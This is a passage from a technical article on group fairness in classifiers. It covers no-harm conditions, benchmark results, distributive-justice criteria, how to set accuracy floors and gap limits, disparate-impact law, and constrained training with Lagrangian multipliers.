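The no-harm condition requires A_g(f) ≥ A_g(f₀) for every group. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) combines this condition with a fairness constraint and trains a separate classifier for each group on top of a shared representation of the data. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) uses no sensitive attributes and instead learns how to divide people into groups. It checks that no group would do better under a single model for everyone (rationality) or with another group's model (envy-freeness). Tavory and colleagues use a similar condition for blocked payments, where each group's level of contested blocks must not rise above its baseline.

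The most thorough test of the condition is NH-Fair, the February 2026 benchmark by Tan and colleagues. Its seven image datasets, with the prediction task and the groups, are:

- CelebA: wavy hair, by sex
- UTKFace: sex, by race
- FairFace: ethnicity, by sex
- Facet: whether a face is visible, by sex
- HAM10000: malignant skin lesions, by age
- Fitz17k: malignant skin conditions, by skin type
- Waterbirds: bird species, by background

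The benchmark uses AUC instead of accuracy for the two medical datasets. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one.

The researchers tried two optimisers and a range of learning rates and other settings for each method on each dataset, and averaged the results over five runs. They chose as the baseline the ordinary model that came closest to the best accuracy any candidate had reached for each group. For every other method, they first looked for models that beat the baseline for both groups, then chose the one with the smallest gap. The tuning matters because a badly tuned baseline would have lowered the floor for every group. The optimiser and the use of pretrained weights clearly affected both accuracy and fairness, while batch size and network depth mattered less.

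For each method, the table counts the datasets with each result on test data. OxonFair has only six results because it doesn't support FairFace's multiple classes.

| Method | What it does | Neither group worse | Only best group worse | Both worse | Only worst group worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | Distorts training images at random | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FSCL | Clusters images of one class across groups | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
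| Mixup | Blends pairs of training images | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Bias Mimicking | Subsamples to align the classes' group mix | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| LAFTR | Hides group membership by adversarial training | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Resampling | Rebalances the training data | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| MCDP | Penalises differences in predictions | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| DFR | Retrains the last layer on balanced data | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
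| Decoupled | Trains a classifier for each group | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| GroupDRO | Trains on the group with the highest loss | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| OxonFair | Sets group cut-offs after training | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GapReg | Penalises group disparities | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| FIS | Selects influential training examples | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 |

Of the 90 results, 39 left both groups worse off and 29 harmed neither. By a count from the published averages, only 16 harmed neither group and also narrowed the gap between them. Nine methods did this at least once, and FSCL did it most often, on four datasets. Seven of the 16 results were on Fitz17k, and none were on CelebA or FairFace.

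The no-harm condition is also hard to verify because even a small drop in either group's accuracy violates it. On validation data, DFR appeared to harm neither group on any of the seven datasets, but on test data this held for only two.

Tan and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which can answer questions about an image without training on the specific task. On UTKFace, Google's Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) was more accurate than the baseline (97.25% against 92.75%) and had a smaller gap. On CelebA, its gap was also smaller (4.47 points against 6.76), but its accuracy was 12 to 14 points lower for both groups. With a 5-point gap limit and no floor, Gemma would pass on CelebA and the baseline would fail.

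Larger versions were usually more accurate on average but not reliably fairer. Across five datasets, the average gap grew from 10.1 points in the 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 to 11.1 in the 90-billion-parameter version, but shrank from 10.5 points in the smallest version of Gemma 3 to 3.2 in the largest. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

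### Equality, priority and sufficiency

The choice of floor also depends on what makes an unequal distribution unjust. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, turn several views from moral philosophy into conditions on each group's average benefit. If a correct prediction counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the average benefit is the group's accuracy. For two groups, the main views become:

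- **Equality:** both groups have the same accuracy.
- **Priority to the worst off:** the model maximises k · min_g A_g(f) + max_g A_g(f), where k is greater than 1.
- **Sufficiency:** every group's accuracy is at least a threshold t.

Among the six models, a strict egalitarian would prefer model 5, at 80% and 79%, because it has the smallest gap. A prioritarian would choose model 3 for any k above 1. As k grows, the worst group outweighs everything else, and the prioritarian rule approaches minimax fairness. A sufficientarian with a threshold of 80% would accept every model except model 5 and would see no injustice in the baseline's 13-point gap.

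Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, illustrate the appeal of sufficiency with a shortage of medicine. Ten people each need five units to survive, but only forty units are available. If everyone got four units, all ten would die, whereas giving five units each to eight people could save those eight.

A gap limit is a relaxed form of equality, and a minimum for every group is a form of sufficiency. The no-harm condition rests on the Pareto principle, which favours changes that benefit someone and harm nobody. A best-group floor with a gap limit suits people who value equality but also care how well everyone does, though it doesn't exactly match any of these three principles.

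All of this assumes that accuracy is a good measure of benefit. Mittelstadt and colleagues think equal accuracy suits cases where both kinds of error do the same harm, such as offering someone left-handed or right-handed scissors. Baumann and colleagues give the example of a cancer drug for which this kind of assumption fails. A patient loses 0.4 years of healthy life if untreated, 0.8 if treated with severe side effects, and none if treated without them. The drug is worth taking only if the chance of avoiding severe side effects is above 50%. If these side effects are more common in a minority group, equal treatment rates could lead doctors to treat minority patients whom the drug is likely to harm and refuse majority patients whom it would help.

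Hertweck and colleagues also object to applying a sufficiency threshold to a group's average. If 95% of a group fall just short of the threshold and 5% are far above it, the average can pass even though nearly everyone in the group has too little. Conversely, the average can fail when 95% are just above the threshold and 5% are far below it.

The objection to accuracy is weak when a system makes only one prediction per person. Each label is right or wrong, so 85% accuracy means that 85% of the group got a correct label. The objection is stronger when people use a system repeatedly. If a speech recogniser is right 80% of the time for 70% of a group and 99% of the time for the rest, the group's accuracy is 85.7%, but most members get less than 85%.

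Hertweck and colleagues reply that minimum rate constraints can be read as a check on whether a system's failures fall too heavily on one group, rather than as a test of whether each person has enough. They also suggest a version that would meet the objection by requiring at least a set share of every group, such as 90%, to be above the individual threshold. Requiring equal shares instead would bring back the risk of levelling down.

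### Whether people regard equal accuracy as fair

*Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) asked 85 people to rate models that detect cancer in two unnamed racial groups. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and one trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants rated three options for the final system on a seven-point scale: 88% accuracy for both groups, 83% for both, or 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B. The 28 questions varied in the accuracy of the separate models and the amount of training data for each group.

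Participants preferred equal accuracy in the final system when the separate models were equally accurate and when participants had no information about those models. When the separate models differed in accuracy by 10 points, participants gave the highest average rating to the option that kept the difference. Its lead over equal accuracy at the midpoint was statistically significant, but its lead over equal accuracy at the higher level was weaker.

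Support for keeping the difference in accuracy seemed to depend on its cause. Support was clearest when the group with more training data had the lower accuracy, which suggests that this group's cases were harder to predict. When the group with more data had the higher accuracy, ratings of the three options did not differ significantly.

Participants didn't clearly prefer 88% for both groups, which is odd because that option would help Race B without hurting Race A. Tong and colleagues think participants used the separate models as a reference point. Some may also have doubted that the system could reach 88% for Race B.

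The survey ran from November 2023 to January 2024 and recruited through university mailing lists, student residences and data science groups on LinkedIn. Of the 380 people who started it, 186 didn't finish, and the researchers excluded others for inconsistent or hurried answers. The statistical tests treated ratings as independent even though each participant rated every option. The results are modest evidence against requiring a gap of zero when one group is harder to predict, and they provide little evidence about the views of patients or the general public.

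### Whether the best group needs its own floor

A minimum for every group can make a floor on the best group unnecessary. A developer who maximises overall accuracy while requiring at least 85% for every group gains nothing by making the best group's predictions worse. Among the six models, this rule selects model 3, as does the pair of constraints. A prioritarian might add that the best group needs protection least.

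The argument works when there is no gap limit. With one, a developer can comply by lowering the best group's accuracy. The need for a best-group floor therefore depends on whether the gap itself matters. Some people would consider a large gap unfair even if both groups' accuracies were high. A regulator may also impose a gap limit whatever the developer thinks, as in the settlement over Meta's housing ads that Imana and colleagues studied.

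The case for protecting the best group is strongest when some groups are harder to predict accurately than others. Suppose the highest achievable accuracy is 93% for one group and 78% for another. A minimum for every group can't exceed 78%, so a model that is 78% accurate for both groups would pass, even with a 15-point gap limit. A 92% floor on the best group would reject that model.

Separate minimums of 92% and 78% would also reject it. They would also protect any groups in between, whose accuracy can fall as far as the gap limit allows under a best-group floor. Separate minimums are better when a developer can justify a number for each group, which is difficult when the groups are combinations of race, sex and age, some with only a few members in the data. A best-group floor requires only one number, and the developer can base it on the accuracy the model has already achieved for its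 best group.

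## Setting the floor and the gap limit

A 92% floor may be easy to reach on one dataset and impossible on another. A developer should therefore measure the trade-off before choosing the numbers:

1. Train the baseline model and record each group's accuracy on held-out data, which the model did not see in training.
2. For each group, train the same kind of model with nearly all the weight on that group's errors, and record the highest accuracy the group reaches.
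3. Take a series of floors, from the baseline's best-group accuracy downwards. At each one, find the model with the smallest gap among those that meet the floor.
4. Record that gap and the worst group's accuracy.
5. Choose a floor, then set the gap limit at or slightly above the smallest gap found for it.

Step 2 can rule out some pairs of numbers early. The floor can't be higher than the best accuracy any group can reach. Together, the two constraints also guarantee every group an accuracy of at least τ − δ, so τ − δ can't be higher than the best accuracy attainable for the hardest group. In the five-model example, the larger group reaches 93% at best and the smaller group 86%. A floor of 92% with a 5-point gap limit would require at least 87% for the smaller group, which none of the models reaches. A pair that meets these conditions can still be impossible, because a single model has to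 satisfy both constraints. A floor of 90% with a 4-point gap limit requires only 86% for the smaller group, but none of the five models satisfies both constraints.

Steps 3 and 4 trace a curve. Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, define a similar one for overall accuracy: the smallest fairness violation that any model of a given kind can achieve while its accuracy stays at or above a threshold. If no model reaches the threshold, they set the violation to its maximum of 1. For the five models, with the larger group as the reference group, the sweep gives:

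| Floor τ (%) | Model with the smallest gap | Smallest gap (points) | Worst group's accuracy (%) | Gap added per extra point of floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5 | 1 | 79 | – |
| 87 | 4 | 3 | 84 | 0.29 |
| 91 | 3 | 5 | 86 | 0.5 |
| 92 | 2 | 9 | 83 | 4 |
| 93 | 1 | 13 | 80 | 4 |

Raising the floor from 87% to 91% widens the smallest possible gap from 3 points to 5, and raising it again to 93% widens the gap to 13. The worst group's accuracy peaks at 86% when the floor is 91%. A floor of 87% or lower allows model 4, which is worse than model 3 for both groups. If the developer can mix models at random, any floor below 91% allows some mixture of models 3 and 4 that is worse than model 3 for both groups. A floor of 91% with a gap limit of 5 points is therefore the natural choice, unless the developer has a reason to protect the larger group further.

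### What one more point of floor costs

The last column of the table gives μ (mu), the number of points the smallest possible gap grows when the floor rises by one point. Let G(τ) be the smallest possible gap at floor τ. If the best group's accuracy is exactly at the floor, the worst group's accuracy is τ − G(τ), and raising the floor by one point changes it by 1 − μ points. A higher floor therefore makes both groups more accurate when μ is below 1, but when μ is above 1, the best group gains accuracy and the worst group loses it. The worst group's accuracy is highest where μ passes 1, which in the example is at a floor of 91%.

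Optimisation methods call this price a multiplier. Instead of imposing a floor, a developer can give the best group's accuracy a weight of μ and choose the model with the lowest value of

gap − μ × (best group's accuracy).

With μ = 1, this is the same as maximising the worst group's accuracy. Any weight between 0.5 and 4 selects model 3. At exactly 4, models 1, 2 and 3 tie. No weight selects model 2 alone, but a floor of 92% does. A developer who needs a particular level of accuracy should therefore set a floor rather than guess a weight. Some training methods adjust the weight until the model meets the floor.

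Tightening the gap limit also lowers overall accuracy. In *Algorithm Design*, Liang, Lu and Mu (2021) consider a designer who minimises overall error while keeping the gap below a limit, and they note that the multiplier on the limit acts as the designer's weight on fairness. Among the five models, tightening the limit from 13 points to 5 lowers overall accuracy by 0.4 points, or 0.05 for each point of gap. Tightening it from 5 to 3 lowers accuracy by another 3.6 points, or 1.8 for each point of gap.

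A developer can control the trade-off by setting τ and finding the smallest gap, by setting δ and finding the highest floor that some model can meet, or by setting the percentage loss allowed from the baseline. Small changes in these settings matter near the bend in the curve. For example, a 3% loss from the baseline's 93% gives a floor of 90.2% and selects model 3, which has a gap of 5 points, while a 2% loss gives a floor of 91.1% and selects model 2, which has a gap of 9 points.

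The three settings also behave differently after retraining. If better data raise the baseline's best-group accuracy to 95%, a fixed floor of 91% permits a loss of 4 points instead of 2. A floor set by a maximum percentage loss rises with the baseline. A gap limit alone sets no minimum accuracy for either model.

### Why the curve bends

Liang and colleagues explain where such a bend comes from. They compare algorithms by each group's error and the gap between the two errors. One algorithm dominates another if neither group's error is higher, the gap is no larger, and at least one of the three is smaller. The fairness-accuracy frontier consists of the results that no feasible algorithm dominates.

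All five models in the example are on the frontier. Models 4 and 5 are worse than model 3 for both groups, but they have smaller gaps, so model 3 doesn't dominate them. Choosing a model on the frontier therefore doesn't prevent levelling down. Some people accept such results. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 31% of participants chose more equal payments that left everyone worse off.

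The shape of the frontier depends on which group has the lower error at each group's best point, where the designer minimizes that group's error. The inputs are group-balanced if each group has the lower error at its own best point. They are group-skewed if one group has the lower error at its own best point and an equal or lower error at the other group's best point.

In the group-balanced case, every move along the frontier helps one group and hurts the other. A model that narrows the gap by making both groups worse is never on the frontier, because some better model has a gap at least as small. In the group-skewed case, the frontier also has a stretch where the gap can shrink only if both groups' errors rise.

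The five models are group-skewed because even under model 3, which is the most accurate for the smaller group, accuracy is still 5 points higher for the larger group. From model 1 to model 3, the frontier rises in accuracy for the smaller group and falls for the larger one. It then continues to models 4 and 5, where accuracy falls for both. Adding model 6, which is more accurate for the smaller group, makes the example group-balanced. The equal mixture of models 3 and 6 is 88% accurate for both groups, so it has higher accuracy for each group and a smaller gap than models 4 and 5.

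Skew can arise when the same inputs are more informative about one group, as when medical records are more accurate for high-income patients. Balance is more likely when an input means different things for different groups. For example, frequent address changes might indicate good credit among high earners who move for new jobs, but bad credit among low earners who move because of evictions.

The paper illustrates the skewed case with a small example. Half of each group has a true answer of yes, and a yes-or-no score is right for 75% of one group and 67% of the other. Following the score leaves a gap of 8.3 points, while guessing gives both groups 50% accuracy and no gap. Mixing the two strategies gives every result in between, and each point of gap removed lowers accuracy by 3 points for the better-served group and 2 points for the other.

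The frontier changes again if the algorithm knows each person's group, because it can then use the best rule for each group, and serving one well doesn't hold back the other. Liang and colleagues prove that the worse-off group then has its lowest possible error everywhere on the frontier. The only way to narrow the gap is to make the other group worse off, which lowers the floor by exactly one point for each point of gap removed. Since lowering the floor doesn't improve the worst group's accuracy, a developer would accept a lower floor only for the sake of equality itself or to satisfy an outside rule.

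These results assume that the designer knows the whole population and can use any rule based on the available inputs, but real developers have limited samples and can use only some kinds of model. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) develops statistical inference for the frontier. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study how far a model trained on limited data falls from its intended point on the frontier. They analyse one linear model shared by two groups and measure error by squared loss.

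The paper finds that with limited data, the model's weighted average error may rise only slightly while one group's error increases and the other's falls. A developer might therefore aim for model 3 and end up with a different split of error between the groups. It also bounds the error along the whole frontier at once, which suits a sweep that reuses the same data for every floor. The bound shrinks with the square root of each group's sample size, so halving it takes about four times as much data from both groups.

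This affects whose data the developer should collect. If the developer knows how the inputs are distributed in each group, Fallah and colleagues recommend collecting more outcomes from groups that carry more weight in the objective, have noisier outcomes or have more variable inputs. If the developer doesn't know these distributions and the groups follow very different patterns, samples of more equal size work better. Their exact guarantees are for linear prediction, but they find similar effects in logistic regression, which is closer to the classifiers discussed here.

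### Cheaper sweeps

Training a separate model for every floor is slow. Taufiq and colleagues instead train one neural network that takes the fairness weight as an extra input. The weight varies at random during training, so the network learns many trade-offs. The developer can then change the weight and measure accuracy and fairness without retraining. In their experiments, training took one run of about 105 minutes, compared with about 40 runs of 85 to 100 minutes each for methods that train a new model for each trade-off.

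They also calculate confidence intervals from held-out data. The upper limit on the smallest achievable violation is easier to calculate, because any violation that a trained model reaches is achievable. The lower limit is harder, since a better model may exist that nobody has trained. To allow for this, they train a few ordinary models (two in the main experiments) and lower the limit if any of them beats the network's curve.

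The intervals help to distinguish a poor method from a hard dataset. Across the datasets and fairness measures tested, 45% of the results from adversarial training were above the interval, so a model at least as accurate and at least as fair probably existed. The same was true of 21% of the results from one widely used method that enforces fairness constraints during training. A sweep with a weak method would make the floor seem to require a larger gap than it does.

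The curves also differed between datasets. On CelebA, the difference in selection rates rose sharply once accuracy passed 90%, while on the Adult census data it rose gradually. These experiments used overall accuracy and parity measures. A developer would need to use the best group's accuracy and the accuracy gap instead, and the bend could move.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Debias Once*, use a different design. They train two sets of network weights together, one aimed at accuracy and the other at fairness. The user then picks a number α (alpha) between 0 and 1, and the model uses the mixture

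(1 − α) × accuracy weights + α × fairness weights.

Training draws a random α for each batch, so the mixtures work as well as the two ends. On average, this takes 36% longer than training one ordinary model and doubles the memory use. On one census dataset, the paper's table of running times lists 4.25 seconds for this method and 3.53 seconds for an ordinary model, so 100 ordinary models would take 353 seconds. (The abstract appears to swap the two timings, comparing 3.53 seconds with 425.) Accuracy and fairness were mostly similar to those of separately trained models, with demographic parity as the main fairness measure.

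Han and colleagues want users to be able to change the trade-off after deployment, for example because fairness laws differ between regions. An adjustable α doesn't enforce a floor, so the developer still has to measure group accuracy at each setting and block any setting that breaks the constraints.

### When no model meets both numbers

A failed search doesn't prove that a pair is impossible, for the same reason that Taufiq and colleagues' lower limit is difficult. Unless the test in step 2 has ruled the pair out, the developer should first try another training method. The developer should then try better inputs, especially ones that are informative about the worst group. Liang and colleagues point out that new inputs can turn a group-skewed problem into a group-balanced one, which removes the stretch of the frontier where both groups lose accuracy.

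If still no model satisfies the pair, the developer can use the trade-off rate between the floor and the gap limit to decide which to relax. Suppose the floor τ is 90% and the gap limit δ is 4 points. The rate at this floor is 0.5. The gap limit is the better one to relax, because raising it by 1 point admits model 3 (91% and 86%), while admitting model 4 (87% and 84%) requires lowering the floor by 3 points.

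With τ = 92 and δ = 5, the advice reverses, and it is better to lower the floor than to raise the gap limit. Keeping the floor would require raising the gap limit by 4 points, to 9, to admit model 2, which is 92% accurate for the larger group and 83% for the smaller one. Lowering the floor by one point admits model 3, which is one point less accurate for the larger group but three points more accurate for the smaller one.

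A developer who knows each person's group could also satisfy τ = 90 and δ = 4 by taking model 3 and deliberately reversing enough of the larger group's correct predictions to lower that group's accuracy from 91% to 90%. This helps nobody, so developers should treat a pair of τ and δ values as infeasible if only such changes can satisfy it.

### Fixed resources

Some pairs of floor and gap limit can't be met because scans, places or loans are limited. *Resource-constrained Fairness* proves that when the number of positive decisions is fixed, minimising the worst-off group's harm equalises harm across groups. As long as one group is better off, moving some of its resources to the worst-off group lowers the largest harm. The paper therefore treats redistribution under a fixed budget as legitimate, and deliberately leaving resources unused as levelling down.

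The proof requires harm to fall steadily as more of a group's members receive the resource. Recall meets this condition but accuracy doesn't, as the screening example from the start shows. Suppose the hospital can scan 440 people and gives 220 scans to each group, then moves 20 scans from the least certain cases in group A to the most promising unscanned cases in group B. Suppose also that 4 of the 20 people in A are ill and 6 of the 20 in B are.

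| | Group A before | Group A after | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill people scanned | 180 | 176 | 140 | 146 |
| Recall (%) | 90 | 88 | 70 | 73 |
| Accuracy (%) | 94 | 95.2 | 86 | 85.2 |

The hospital finds two more ill people, and the recall gap narrows from 20 points to 15. But the accuracy gap widens from 8 points to 10, because most of the people who lost a scan and most of those who gained one were healthy. An accuracy floor also fails to protect the four ill people in group A who lost a scan, since their group's accuracy rose. With fixed resources, a developer should set both constraints on recall or another measure that reflects who benefits.

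If the recall floor for group A is 88%, the hospital can't move any more scans to group B without falling below it. To narrow the gap further, it needs additional scans for group B. *Resource-constrained Fairness* suggests calculating how much extra capacity would equalize harm between groups while keeping total harm at its current level. It adds that giving disadvantaged groups new resources is often easier politically than taking existing ones from others.

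The accuracy lost by requiring equal harm also changes with capacity. In the paper's experiments, the loss was usually largest when the number of positive decisions was close to what an unconstrained classifier would make, and smaller when resources were very scarce or plentiful. It is small at the extremes because the classifiers can disagree about only a few people. For example, two classifiers that each select 2% of people can disagree about at most 4% of them, so their overall accuracies differ by at most 4 points. A hospital that doubles its number of scanners should repeat the sweep rather than keep the old numbers.

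### Clinical and safety minimums

A sweep shows which floors and gap limits are achievable, but it doesn't determine which are acceptable. *Resource-constrained Fairness* notes that medical teams often have to agree on an acceptable overall recall for early cancer detection, and suggests choosing a limit for each group in a similar way. Such a minimum usually applies to every patient group, so it sets a lower bound on τ − δ rather than on τ. If a hospital won't use a test that is less than 85% accurate for any group and sets a 91% floor for the best group, the gap limit can be at most 6 points.

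The floor must also be higher than the accuracy of a classifier that does nothing useful. In the screening example, 20% of each group is ill, so a test that cleared everyone would be 80% accurate and would meet any floor of 80% or lower.

### Business necessity and alternatives in US law

US employment law offers another way to derive the two numbers. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers practices that appear neutral but disadvantage a protected group, an effect called disparate impact. A challenger must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If this defense succeeds, the challenger can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative with less disparate impact.

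In *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) place these steps on a graph of performance against fairness. The challenger's evidence establishes the gap, and the employer's defence establishes the necessary performance. The last step is to check whether some model performs as well with a smaller gap. Business necessity therefore serves as the floor, and the employer's gap is compared with the smallest gap possible at that floor. The analogy is loose because these cases usually compare selection rates and the performance of the whole practice. The law does not set a minimum accuracy for the best group.

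Challengers rarely have the data or computing power to trace the frontier of a large model. Cen and colleagues derive a formula that a challenger can fit to as few as seven small models and extrapolate to a large one. The challenger would still need test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the large model's size and the amount of data used to train it. The researchers have tested the formula only on synthetic data, so its value as evidence about a real hiring system is uncertain.

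There is now a dispute over how much performance an employer must give up for a smaller gap. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that the federal guidelines on disparate impact in employment are unconstitutional. In its reading, a practice needs only a rational connection to a valid business purpose, and an alternative must be equally effective, including on cost. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer's judgement prevails.

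Suppose the gaps in the five-model example were gaps in hiring rates. Compared with the baseline, model 3 would cut the gap from 13 points to 5 and lower overall accuracy from 90.4% to 90.0%. Under the opinion's reading, an employer could reject model 3 for that 0.4-point difference. Model 3 would be harder to reject under the standard that Cen and colleagues describe, which requires comparable performance without undue hardship.

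The opinion also treats neutral changes made to alter racial balance as intentional discrimination. An employer that tunes a hiring model to meet a gap limit between racial groups could therefore face a claim from the group whose results got worse. The opinion cites *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case about what was effectively levelling down. New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better, denying promotions to candidates who had earned them. The Court ruled against the city because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

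The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains that the opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims. The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional* advises employers to keep documenting business necessity. A record of the sweep could serve that purpose, since it would show the performance the employer needed and the alternatives it considered.

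Federal agencies are moving away from disparate impact elsewhere too. A Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule removed it from the main credit discrimination regulation, effective July 21, 2026, though Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will agree. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has proposed rescinding its guidelines on employee selection, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The Supreme Court is due to consider the role of disparate-impact evidence in a school admissions case, and its decision could also affect employment law, according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*.

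## Enforcing the constraints during training

Once a developer has chosen a floor and a gap limit, training must produce a model that meets both. Ordinary training changes the model's parameters, θ, in small steps that lower the average loss, without constraining any group's accuracy. The usual remedy is a Lagrangian, a function that adds each constraint's violation, weighted by an adjustable multiplier, to the loss.

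A floor on whichever group is best makes the problem non-convex, so the developer first names a reference group r. The Lagrangian is then

loss(θ) + λ₀ (τ − A_r(θ)) + Σ_g λ_g (A_r(θ) − A_g(θ) − δ)

The sum runs over all groups except r. The multiplier λ₀ (lambda) applies to the floor, and each λ_g applies to one group's gap. Each bracket is positive when the model violates that constraint and negative when the model satisfies it with a margin. These gap constraints enforce the full gap limit only while r stays the best group. If another group might overtake r, the developer needs a constraint for every pair of groups in both directions, which for ten groups means 90 gap constraints instead of nine.

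Training alternates between two steps. The model step changes θ to lower the Lagrangian while the multipliers stay fixed. The multiplier step then raises the weight on each violated constraint and lowers the others, but never below zero:

λ₀ ← max{0, λ₀ + η(τ − A_r)}

λ_g ← max{0, λ_g + η(A_r − A_g − δ)}

Here η (eta) is the step size. In the running example, the baseline model is 93% accurate for the larger (reference) group and 80% accurate for the smaller one. With τ = 0.90, δ = 0.05, η = 5 and both multipliers starting at zero, the floor's multiplier would become 5 × (0.90 − 0.93) = −0.15, which is negative, so it stays at 0. The gap's multiplier rises to 5 × (0.93 − 0.80 − 0.05) = 0.40.

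At this point the Lagrangian encourages levelling down. The gap term shrinks as much when the larger group loses a point of accuracy as when the smaller group gains one, and only the ordinary loss penalises the larger group's loss of accuracy. Suppose the next model is 88% and 82% accurate. The floor's multiplier rises to 0.10 and the gap's to 0.45, so the constraint terms still favour lower accuracy for the larger group, with a net weight of 0.35. If the accuracies stayed there, the two multipliers would become equal only after seven more updates. A larger step size for the floor's multiplier would shorten the delay.

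### Surrogates for the model, true accuracy for the multipliers

The model step needs a gradient, and accuracy doesn't provide a useful one. Changing a score from 0.61 to 0.62 leaves the label the same, so a tiny change in θ usually has no effect on accuracy. Developers therefore replace accuracy with a smooth function, called a surrogate.

A model can satisfy a constraint on a surrogate while its true accuracies violate the intended constraint. Suppose the surrogate is the average loss, and group A has 5 errors per 100 people with a loss of 6 each, while group B has 15 errors per 100 with a loss of 2 each. Ignoring the small losses on correct predictions, both groups have an average loss of 0.30, so the surrogate gap is zero even though the accuracy gap is 10 points.

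Other surrogates err in the opposite direction. The hinge function gives an upper bound on the quantity it replaces, so a model that meets the hinge version of a constraint also meets the true one. But if the model labels someone in the reference group correctly with a margin of 3, that person adds 1 to the true count of correct predictions and 4 to the hinge version. As a result, an acceptable gap can look far too wide.

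Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, noticed that only the model step needs a surrogate, because the multiplier step uses the size of each violation, which the developer can calculate from true accuracies. Their proxy-Lagrangian therefore uses surrogates to update the model and true accuracies to update the multipliers. For the floor, λ₀ keeps rising until the reference group's true accuracy reaches τ, whatever the surrogate's value.

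One experiment tested the idea on the Adult census data with linear models. Recall for each group (women, men, Black people and white people) had to be at least 95% of overall recall. The table gives results on test data for the two groups that started below that level.

| Training method | Error (%) | Women's recall, as % of overall | Black people's recall, as % of overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 14.2 | 89.5 | 81.6 |
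| Hinge surrogates in both steps | 15.5 | 106 | 111 |
| Surrogates for the model, true rates for the multipliers | 14.2 | 94.4 | 94.9 |

Using surrogates in both steps met the constraints by a wide margin but raised the error by 1.3 points. The proxy-Lagrangian did not raise the error. It met the constraints on the training data but narrowly missed them on the test data, because it had left no margin.

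Applied to the floor and the gap limit, the procedure is:

1. Choose the reference group, τ, δ and the step sizes, and set all multipliers to zero.
2. Draw a batch of examples that includes every group, and compute the model's predictions.
3. Estimate each group's true accuracy from recent predictions, and update the multipliers.
4. Replace each accuracy in the Lagrangian with its surrogate, and take one gradient step on θ.
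5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, saving a copy of the model at regular intervals.
6. Measure the true accuracies of the saved copies on held-out data, discard those that violate a constraint, and keep the one with the best value of the objective.

### When the multipliers oscillate

The last copy isn't always the best one, because training may never settle. Suppose the developer wants the smallest gap with a floor of 92% for the larger group. Of the five models, model 2 (92% and 83%) meets this goal, but no weight on the larger group's accuracy makes it the only best choice. Just below a weight of 4, the model step selects model 3, whose 91% misses the floor, so the multiplier rises past 4. The model step then switches to model 1, whose 93% exceeds the floor, so the multiplier falls again. In the training log, this problem appears as a multiplier that keeps swinging while the group accuracies jump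 between the same few values.

Cotter and colleagues describe training as a game in which one player chooses the model and the other chooses the multipliers. For complicated models such as neural networks, the game may have no stable outcome with a single model. Under general conditions, a stable outcome does exist if the first player can use a random mixture of models, and with m constraints the mixture needs at most m + 1 models. In the example, an equal mixture of models 1 and 3 gives accuracies of 92% and 83%.

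To find a good mixture, Cotter and colleagues save many copies of the model during training and then solve a linear program for each copy's share. The shares minimize the average error while satisfying the constraints on average. In the Adult experiment, this reduced 100 saved models to three and also lowered the error.

By the same calculation, a mixture of models can satisfy values of τ and δ that no single model satisfies. With τ = 90 and δ = 4, models 1 to 6 all fail. A mixture that uses model 3 for 90% of predictions and model 6 for 10% is 90.4% accurate for the larger group and 86.4% for the smaller one, so it passes.

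The drawback is that two people with identical data can get different predictions, which is unacceptable in many applications. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* therefore also tests single models. It ranks the saved copies by loss and again by their worst constraint violation, then picks the copy whose worse rank is best. No other copy can beat it on both measures, but the rule can select a copy that violates a constraint even when another meets them all. If the accuracy floor is strict, the developer should first discard the copies that violate a constraint.

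The last copy can turn out badly, as it did in the paper's bank marketing experiment. The constraint allowed each of five age groups a selection rate at most 2 points above the overall rate. With hinge surrogates in both steps, the last copy predicted that no client would subscribe. This satisfied the constraint, since every selection rate was zero, but raised the test error from 9.4% to 11.4%. With true rates in the multiplier step, the last copy's error was 9.5%, and the best saved copy's was 9.3%. An accuracy floor of 88% would not have ruled out the model that predicted no subscribers, because its accuracy was 88.6%.

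### A budget for overall performance

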